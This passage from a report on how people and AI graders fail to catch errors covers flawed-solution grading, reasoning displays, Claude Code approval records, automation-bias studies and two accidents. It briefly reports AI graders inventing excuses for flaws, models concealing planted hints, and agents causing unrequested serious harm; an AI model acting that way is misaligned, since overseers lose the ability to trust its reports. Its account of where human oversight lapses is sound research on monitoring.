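An AI classifier sorted what the models wrote while grading by how they had approached the task. Often the model had solved the problem from scratch before judging the solution. It then either overlooked the flaw or noticed something odd and made up an excuse for it. In one case, a solution about a bicycle trip left out a subtraction, and DeepSeek R1 wrote that the student must have done it "internally". The models mostly stopped making excuses when the final answer was wrong. The classifier agreed with human labels only about three quarters of the time, and what a model writes may not reflect how it reached its grade.

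To get around that problem, the researchers examined activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For four models whose inner workings are open to inspection, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether a solution's reasoning was sound. In one model, the probe was right about 89% of the time on solutions the model had graded accurately, but less than half the time on flawed solutions the model had wrongly accepted. However, the researchers had trained this probe only on cases where the model's grade was accurate, so it could have learned to predict the grade, which would make it wrong whenever the model was wrong. A second probe, whose training included the wrongly accepted solutions, did little better than chance on them, which suggests that any trace of the flaw in the activations was at least hard to read.

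The best evidence comes from activation patching, which changes a model's activations directly. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had accepted as valid and copied each one with the final answer increased by one. They ran the model on the copy and saved its activations at the position of the answer. Then they ran it on the original solution, substituting the saved activations at that position. The model was still reading the original text, but its internal representation of the answer came from the wrong number.

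This reversed 52% to 86% of verdicts, depending on the model. Changing the number in the text itself reversed 51% to 87%. The models had therefore passed many of these solutions partly because the answer was right.

The test does not show that the models could detect the original flaw once the right answer was replaced with a wrong one, because even a grader that missed the flaw would be right to reject the solution for its wrong answer. To find out whether a right answer makes graders miss flaws, researchers would need to check that the model rejects the altered solution for the original flaw and not just for its answer.

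Sun and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training that rewards right answers, but they did not compare models with different training. They also tested process reward models, which score individual steps. One with 7 billion parameters caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, but only 67.8% of those with right answers. They suggest that outcomes may have influenced its training indirectly. Developers often label a step automatically by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. This method can label a bad step as good if the model is strong enough to recover from it.

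An AI checker's performance also depends on what people ask it to look for. When Park and colleagues asked an AI judge only whether the moral reasoning contained an error, it caught 31% of omissions and raised false alarms on 20% of clean reasoning. When they gave it definitions of the three kinds of flaw, it caught 79% without raising more false alarms. When they told it to look specifically for missing premises, it caught 90% but raised false alarms on half of the clean reasoning.

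The definitions raised the judge's sensitivity to omissions from about 0.3 to 1.6, by the same formula as before. The instruction to look for missing premises gave a sensitivity of only about 1.3, so the extra flaws it caught came from a greater readiness to object. An organisation that counted only the flaws its checker caught would choose that instruction and then have to deal with the false alarms.

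### Whether showing the reasoning helps people judge answers

Developers often present written reasoning as a way for users to catch wrong answers. Catching wrong answers is a different task from finding flawed reasoning behind right ones, but both depend on people checking the steps. If people treat the mere presence of reasoning as a sign of quality, showing it will make them accept more answers, both right and wrong.

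Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. When Theta gave no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Adding links to sources instead of an explanation worked better, raising agreement with right answers to 73% and lowering agreement with wrong ones to 68%, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

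Some people did read the explanations critically. A few wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves. For example, one included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside figures that implied about half. People agreed with 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so Kim and colleagues could not test whether people would object to the same flaw in the explanation for a right answer.

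People may also give reasoning too much weight when they know what it leaves out. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people decide which job candidates to hire. In the second half of the task, participants could see a rating of each candidate's personality and knew that the AI could not. They made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, then decided again. Final decisions matched the recommendation 77.3% of the time among participants who saw only the recommendation, 81.3% among those who also saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% among those who saw longer reasoning.

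These increases are small, but they reduced how much participants gained from the personality rating. Having that rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning and by 15.0 points among those who saw the longer version. The AI's reasoning could be sensible in what it covered and still leave out the most important of the three ratings. The researchers had told participants about this omission, yet the reasoning still made them somewhat more likely to go along with the AI.

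Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to measure misplaced trust directly in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged whether eight AI answers were correct, and earned 25 cents for every accurate judgement. Four of the answers were wrong. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, and each group saw different information alongside the question.

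They defined false trust as the share of the answers a person accepted that were in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
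| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The paper concludes that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased false trust, but its figures contradict this. False trust was highest when people saw only the answer. Full reasoning led people to accept more right answers and about as many wrong ones, which is an improvement. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but it raised acceptance of right answers by much more.

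Showing people arguments for and against the answer led to the least false trust, and it was the only format with which they accepted noticeably fewer wrong answers than with the answer alone. The idea is promising, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of 7 points could easily be due to chance. No format made people good at the task. Their overall accuracy ranged from 54% to 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

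False trust is also hard to compare between systems, because it depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table for full reasoning, but the AI were right 95% of the time, only 3.7% of the answers they accepted would be wrong, compared with 41.9% in the experiment. They would still accept 54% of the wrong answers they saw. An organisation could therefore have low false trust just because its AI is rarely wrong. Like overreliance, false trust does not account for flawed reasoning behind right answers.

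People in this experiment do seem to have connected the quality of the reasoning with that of the answer. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached it, and 36% of the time when they said it had not. But reasoning that seemed clear to them was evidently a poor guide to whether the answer was right, since they were less accurate when they found the reasoning helpful (56%) than when they found it unhelpful (67%).

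The layout of the reasoning may also affect how well people check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions in six formats. All the solutions originally reached right answers, but the researchers planted one error in some of them. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the clean solutions. When the solution set out a plan before carrying it out, people found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the clean solutions. Yet more people chose the planned format as their favourite than any other.

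Each of these percentages comes from a small number of judgements, and the formats also differed in length and wording. The participants knew they were looking for errors, so the 95.5% probably overstates what they would catch in ordinary use. Still, the format people preferred wasn't the one they performed best with, so studies that measure only what users like may be misleading. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) found that people rated reasoning as more useful and easier to use when an interface divided it into self-contained, linked steps. Those ratings don't measure whether people would catch more flaws.

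Real reasoning can also be much longer than the examples in these experiments. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), and several complained that the reasoning was too long and repetitive, or that they could not trace conclusions back to their premises. Readers can also check only the steps that the model writes down. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), Mehta ran more than 9,000 tests on 11 models and found that they almost never mentioned hints planted in the question unless asked about them.

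## Records from working systems and accident investigations

Most participants in the experiments described so far knew researchers were testing their judgement, and many were told to look for mistakes. People who use AI in their ordinary work usually have no researcher watching them. Companies can log what these people approve, reject and interrupt, but the logs rarely show whether an approved action was a mistake, or whether anyone read it before approving it.

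### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. When Anthropic collected its first set of records, the agent asked permission before each action by default. Users could approve actions one by one or switch to full auto-approval, which let the agent work without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions, people used it in over 40% of sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of its turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

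One interpretation is that programmers scrutinize an agent less because, after approving thousands of harmless actions, they no longer want to see each one, and that their extra interruptions don't make up for the approvals they no longer give. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply such context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

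Anthropic prefers another interpretation, that experienced users now let the agent work and intervene when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. This could be a sensible use of their time. Suppose one command in 10,000 is harmful, and reading a command properly takes 15 seconds. A user would then spend about 42 hours reading for every harmful command she had a chance to catch. That is worthwhile if the command would delete a company's customer records, but not if it would overwrite a scratch file. Programmers can also test the finished code, so skipping the review of each step is safer for them than for the pension fund's analyst.

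Records from Anthropic's staff fit this second reading. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent was making fewer mistakes, its users had less reason to intervene. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

The logs can't settle the matter because they record interruptions but not the mistakes that users failed to interrupt. The interruption rate also has several possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. A longer turn gives a user more time to interrupt, even if she is watching less closely. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually keen and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The rise in auto-approval could come partly from cautious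 people using the agent less, and partly from people discovering a setting they would have preferred all along.

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some form in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so there may be less oversight where mistakes are hardest to spot.

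### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would soon stop asking most individual subscribers for permission by default. An automated check called auto mode would block risky actions instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports, among other evidence for the change, that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this means many users were approving "reflexively".

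The approval rate is weak evidence of that. If 1 command in 200 should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. Users who carefully read every command and users who read none could both have approval rates in the high nineties. The figure is a little more worrying because nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically, so the prompts they still saw were for commands they hadn't already decided to allow.

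The same users were much more demanding about plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it starts. They rejected 39% of these, so they did not approve whatever the agent showed them. A plan covers a whole task and probably appears less often than a permission prompt, which would make careful review easier. But users can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, without finding anything wrong with it, so the 39% rejection rate does not measure how well they test an agent's reasoning.

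Many users had stopped reviewing individual commands. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

### One dangerous command among many

Researchers can measure what people miss only if they know where the mistakes are. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

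The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They refused it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. With so many testers, chance could have moved the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way.

The decline has several possible causes that the study can't separate, though it looks like complacency. A tester might approve the fifty-first command out of habit, because she is tired, because fifty harmless commands have made her trust the agent, or because she has realised that she can't lose anything of her own in a test environment. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest and read least from the start.

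About 83% of testers approved a dangerous command even before they had seen many harmless ones in that session. What they learned from the agent's good behaviour during the study can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why the rate started so low. Some may have brought habits from similar tools, and others may have assumed that their job was to finish the coding task.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of the 116 it missed, so they would have added little if the two had worked together. Anthropic did not report how often either of them refused harmless commands in this study, so part of auto mode's advantage could come from being more likely to block any command, harmful or not.

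Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product that lets customers run its agents for longer without stopping, so it had a reason to choose a test in which manual review would do badly. Even so, the rate of 13.6% is so low that manual review of commands could do much better on a test less favourable to Anthropic's case and still look unreliable. The result applies to commands rather than arguments, because the danger was in the text of a single prompt and nobody had to follow a chain of steps or question the reasons for a correct answer.

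*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but they replace checking the code with checking something easier, and some incorrect patches do pass their tests, as the SWE-bench counts showed. The paper also reports that these developers became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix.

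### Recruiters with a better or worse adviser

Usage records can't show whether people check less because the AI is good, since nobody randomly assigns users to better or worse systems. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua randomly assigned 181 professional recruiters to better or worse systems. He paid them their usual hourly rates, which averaged about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided whether to interview the candidate, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew which candidates were good at mathematics.

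One group had no AI. The others had recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and they knew which kind they had. Everyone learned the correct answer after each of the first 12 applications, and the groups with AI received its advice on 8 of those. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, which participants judged without feedback.

Recruiters had to click buttons to reveal parts of an application, so the software could record how much they looked at and for how long. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application, revealed less of it, and followed the AI's advice more often than those with the 75% AI.

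The effect on the quality of their decisions is less certain. Recruiters with the 75% AI were reliably more accurate on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. They also made the right decision more often, but that difference could have been due to chance. The better AI might therefore have affected recruiters' confidence more than their decisions.

Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with either imperfect AI did better on average than those working alone. Some retellings make the result sound worse. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI.

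Dell'Acqua had predicted the drop in effort from a simple model, which is close to the rule for when a check is worth the effort. In the model, a recruiter can follow the AI with no effort or make an effort to learn the right decision for certain. Suppose the effort of checking an application cancels out 20% of what a right decision is worth to her. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, checking raises her accuracy by 25 percentage points, so she checks every application and all her decisions are right. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, checking would add only 15 points, so she follows the advice and 85% of her decisions are right. The employer gets worse decisions with the better AI, but the recruiter is better off, because 85 right decisions out of 100 with no effort are worth more to her than 100 right decisions minus effort equal in value to 20 of them.

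In the full model, the recruiter can choose to check only the doubtful cases, and the conclusion is the same. The model also implies that a recruiter who underrates the AI will make better decisions, because she checks more. This assumes that checking always reveals the truth. In the experiment, the more experienced recruiters did well with the AI that was right 75% of the time, apparently because they thought for themselves, but they did worse than less experienced recruiters when the AI was always right.

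Recruiters knew the AI's accuracy before they started, so the experiment doesn't isolate what they learned from its record. An 85% system would get about 7 of the 8 practice cases right and a 75% system about 6, which is hardly enough to tell them apart. Their trust probably came mostly from the stated accuracy. But the experiment shows that professionals, with money at stake, put less effort into checking a system they believe is better.

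### Clinicians who receive wrong suggestions

In medicine, an AI's mistake can be a missed cancer, and the people checking its work have often trained for years. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

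| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) notes that the ten correct suggestions were included to establish the system's credibility. They may have done so, but every radiologist saw them, so there was no comparison group that saw the system make more early mistakes. The review also warns against applying the percentages to practice, because the AI was simulated. The percentages compare ratings made with correct suggestions to ratings made with wrong ones, so they don't show how the same radiologists would have rated those 12 mammograms without the AI.

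In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then again with the AI six weeks later. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI had got wrong. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

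Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. On those missed cancers, the readers fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, a small difference compared with the fall in detection. Some readers may have looked at the cancer, felt unsure and dismissed it because the AI had not flagged it, which would be a failure of judgement more than of attention.

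The readers did not simply follow the AI's suggestions. On 14 normal cases where it had raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 21% unaided and 39% with its help. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology press, describes one such case, a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers had wrongly marked an area when working alone. The AI then flagged three areas, with suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%, and just two readers marked one. The low scores may have reassured them. The AI did more harm when it failed to flag an abnormality than when it raised a false alarm, much as Skitka's students missed events that their aid had failed to announce.

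Experience seems to help in some tasks. Nine readers took part in the brain scan study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 46.7% among moderately experienced ones. It stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. Expertise offers some protection against a false alarm that an expert can examine and dismiss, but the results for experienced NHS readers show that it offers less when the AI gives them nothing to examine.

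These studies contain far more AI errors than most clinics would tolerate, so they can make AI assistance look worse than it is. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the AI would help overall as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time, even though its errors bias people. For students, whose accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the break-even point would be about 42%.

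AI can also shift attention in a useful direction. In a 2025 study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, they detected cancer more accurately and spent longer looking at real lesions. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* adds that they spent less time on the rest of the breast. That is efficient when the AI has marked the right places, but it makes radiologists less likely to find a cancer elsewhere.

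Reader studies may not predict what happens in clinics, in either direction. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes how American clinics adopted an earlier technology, computer-aided detection, at scale. Later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the assumed benefit, which Pesapane attributes partly to how radiologists read images with it.

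An AI can also make clinicians more confident without changing their conclusions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents reconsidered their readings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, they most often said it was because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. The paper suggests that this may be passive reassurance. A resident could reasonably feel surer because an accurate system agreed with her, but she would have learned nothing new about the image.

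### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

Accident investigators can reconstruct an unchecked failure in more detail than any log or experiment can. On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

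The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error to a GPS antenna cable that came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading but does not account for wind or current. The receiver gave a series of chirps lasting one second and displayed two abbreviations, SOL and DR, on a screen about three inches high. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to detect the change. The ship then drifted off course for more than 30 hours.

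The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes how the officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, using figures from the GPS. The autopilot was steering to keep the GPS position on the planned route, so that position was bound to match the route however far the ship had drifted. Each new plot looked like another success, but the officers could learn nothing from it about the ship's true position. To check that, they needed a source other than the GPS, and they had one on the bridge, a radio navigation system called Loran-C, but they treated it as a backup.

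There were several other clues in the evening, before the grounding. The chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He saw something on the radar at about the right time and place and concluded that it was the buoy, although glare from the sunset kept him from seeing it. When the captain asked about the buoy, the chief officer said they had passed it, but did not mention that he had identified it only by radar.

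The second officer then took over. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged these reports but did not act on them. He also told the captain that he had seen the next buoy. He had not seen it, but said so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The captain looked at the chart and the radar map, which agreed because both relied on the same GPS position. The ship was aground fifteen minutes after the captain left the bridge.

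The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automated system as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, faults in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the clues. The system's long good record may well have contributed to that overreliance. The chief officer had stood watch on this ship for 30 of the previous 36 months, presumably on many voyages when the GPS was right. But the second officer, who ignored the most warnings, had stood watch alone on it for less than three weeks, which was too short to explain his trust in the system. He had been at sea since 1984, and may have brought his trust in navigation equipment with him or picked it up from his colleagues.

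### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second loop of an established test route.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By design, it could not brake in an emergency to reduce the force of a collision and relied on the driver to do so. Uber had deactivated the car's original collision warning and automatic braking. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down towards her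 phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It called the driver's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and criticised Uber for not guarding against it. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019).

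The car's good record is a plausible but incomplete explanation. The driver was distracted throughout the trip, so her attention didn't fade gradually over those 19 minutes. If the car's record made her complacent, it must have done so on earlier trips. But phones also distract drivers of ordinary cars, who have every reason to watch the road. And Uber knew its system was still in development and would sometimes fail, so even a long run of uneventful trips gave the company little excuse for relying on one person's unbroken attention.

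### Why accidents cannot give rates

The two accidents show how a failure can go unchecked, but not how often that happens. Investigators choose cases because something went wrong. They can work out how many accidents followed inattention, but an organisation needs to know how often people are inattentive and how often that leads to an accident.

Suppose a machine makes 100,000 trips and fails dangerously on 100 of them. In the table, attentive overseers miss 5% of these failures. The two columns differ in how common inattention is and how much harm it does.

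| | Inattentive on 20% of trips | Inattentive on 60% of trips |
|---|---|---|
| Failures while the overseer is inattentive | 20 | 60 |
| Failures missed by inattentive overseers | 10 | 5 |
| Failures while the overseer is attentive | 80 | 40 |
| Failures missed by attentive overseers | 4 | 2 |
| Share of accidents that follow inattention | 71% | 71% |

In both cases, an investigator who studied every accident would find inattention behind 71% of them. But inattention is three times as common in the second case as in the first, and an inattentive overseer misses half of the failures in the first case and one in twelve in the second.

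A good record before an accident is just as hard to interpret. If a machine fails once in a thousand trips, most of its failures will come after hundreds of successful trips, whether or not those trips made anyone careless. Knowing the outcome can also make earlier clues seem more obvious than they were. The red lights that the *Royal Majesty*'s lookouts reported were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see. A reader who knows where the ship was can easily tell what the lights meant, but the second officer would have had to work it out.

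Anthropic's records contain a milder version of the problem. Among coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, the company found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged harmless auto-mode sessions more readily, the auto-mode figure would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

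To estimate how often people stop checking, researchers need records of ordinary work in which nothing went wrong. The camera that filmed the driver in Tempe could have supplied them. Footage from a random sample of uneventful trips would have shown how often safety drivers looked away from the road, and whether they looked away more as they gained experience with the car.

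## What overseers say about their checking, compared with what they do

Footage of a safety driver can show when she looked away from the road, but not whether she knew she was taking a risk. Researchers have to ask people about that, and the answers may be wrong. People forget how carefully they checked something, and some don't want to admit that they didn't check it.

### Lapses that users remember

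In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked people about their checking and also recorded it. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, both students and professionals, about times they had accepted its output without looking closely.

The users said they checked less when a task mattered little, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. One of them used to examine the system's work but stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." These reasons roughly match the rule for when a check is worth the effort, with repeated success lowering the estimated chance of an error.

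They differed on whether they noticed their own lapses. One was fully aware of them and called it "more of a discipline problem". Another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Several noticed only after something had visibly gone wrong. One started verifying again after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

The interviews can't show how common such lapses are, because they covered only 12 users and the interviewers described careless acceptance before asking whether it sounded familiar. People also can't report lapses they never discovered. If the invented article had been a real one with the wrong date, the user might have remembered that session as a success.

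### Thirty-six programmers and a hidden defect

Dissanayake and colleagues then had 36 people who knew Python, most at an intermediate level, complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, it wrote code with a visible failure, which failed the supplied tests and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it wrote code with a silent defect, which passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The programmers had to pass the tests before moving on, and they knew that the tests covered only basic functionality.

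They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% for a defect that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable to 75% for one in a billing program, so a different choice of defects could have given a very different average. Programmers who rated themselves as advanced fixed 57% and those who rated themselves as beginners fixed 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

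Few of the failures came from not checking at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did something beyond running the required tests. The researchers traced what happened in the 43 cases where the defect stayed in the code:

| What the programmer did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
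| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

The billing program shows how the three kinds of failed check differ. It was supposed to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the faulty version ignored refunds too. A generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code, might not expose the fault. A programmer who tested a cancelled charge would be checking a real requirement, but the test would pass because the faulty code handled cancellations correctly. She needed to test a charge followed by an equal refund. With $50 charged and $50 refunded, the balance should be zero, but the faulty code would give $50. Even then, she might not realise that $50 was wrong.

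In about two thirds of the failures, the programmer never tested any particular requirement. An employer who told these people to check more might only get more generic checks. After three tasks, halfway through the experiment, the programmers learned how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before (92% and 91% of the time), but more of those checks could reveal the defect, and the programmers interpreted the results better. One said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect "a trap in the questions" and check more thoroughly. This account fits the change in behaviour, although practice with the tasks could also explain some of the improvement.

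The interviewees said they went back to checking after a visible failure, and the experiment offers some support for this. Programmers fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the renewed attention may fade after a single success, though they call the evidence suggestive because only six people were in the second group. Programmers who met the silent defect before the visible failure fixed it 39% of the time, so if the failure had raised attention only briefly, the rate should have fallen back to around 39%, not to 9%. Some of the drop is therefore probably due to chance or to differences between the groups.

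### Feeling vigilant and being vigilant

After each task, the programmers rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the silent defect was still there.

High confidence was fairly reasonable on average. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, and in another third the programmers couldn't finish until they had dealt with whatever made the tests fail. If those repairs worked, about 80% of all the final solutions were correct. But confidence was barely lower for the wrong ones, so an organisation could not have used these ratings to decide which solutions needed a second look. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 when the programmer had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when the defect remained. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

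The programmers also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more informative. They averaged 4.14 for the defects people fixed and 3.49 for those they didn't. The sixteen people who fixed only one of the two silent defects rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on that one. People also gave higher ratings on tasks where they spent more time or ran the code more often than they usually did. But people who generally rated themselves higher were not reliably more thorough than others, so the ratings are useful mainly for comparing one person's thoroughness across tasks.

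Even that may be too generous, because the programmers gave the ratings after finishing. Someone who has just found a bug has good reason to think she checked thoroughly, and might have rated the same effort lower if she had found nothing.

In the recordings, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. They also spent 62% of the time not typing in successful tasks, against 43% in failed ones, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Smart glasses tracked their eyes, with conflicting results. Across all the programmers, people fixed their gaze on new spots less often in successful tasks, but the 16 who had one success and one failure did so more often in the successful one. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish success from failure.

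So the programmers knew fairly well when they had tried harder than usual, but were poor judges of whether their checking had worked. *Waypoint* (2026) cites two studies that found similar gaps. In one, experienced developers took longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. In the other, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but rated it as more secure. Self-rated trust can also understate how much people rely on an adviser. Students in the conversation experiments rated an always-wrong adviser low for reliability but still accepted most of its answers.

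### What workers report about their own checking

Surveys reach far more people than an experiment with smart glasses, and they cover real work. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks and said, for each one, whether they had thought critically and how confident they were that the AI could do it.

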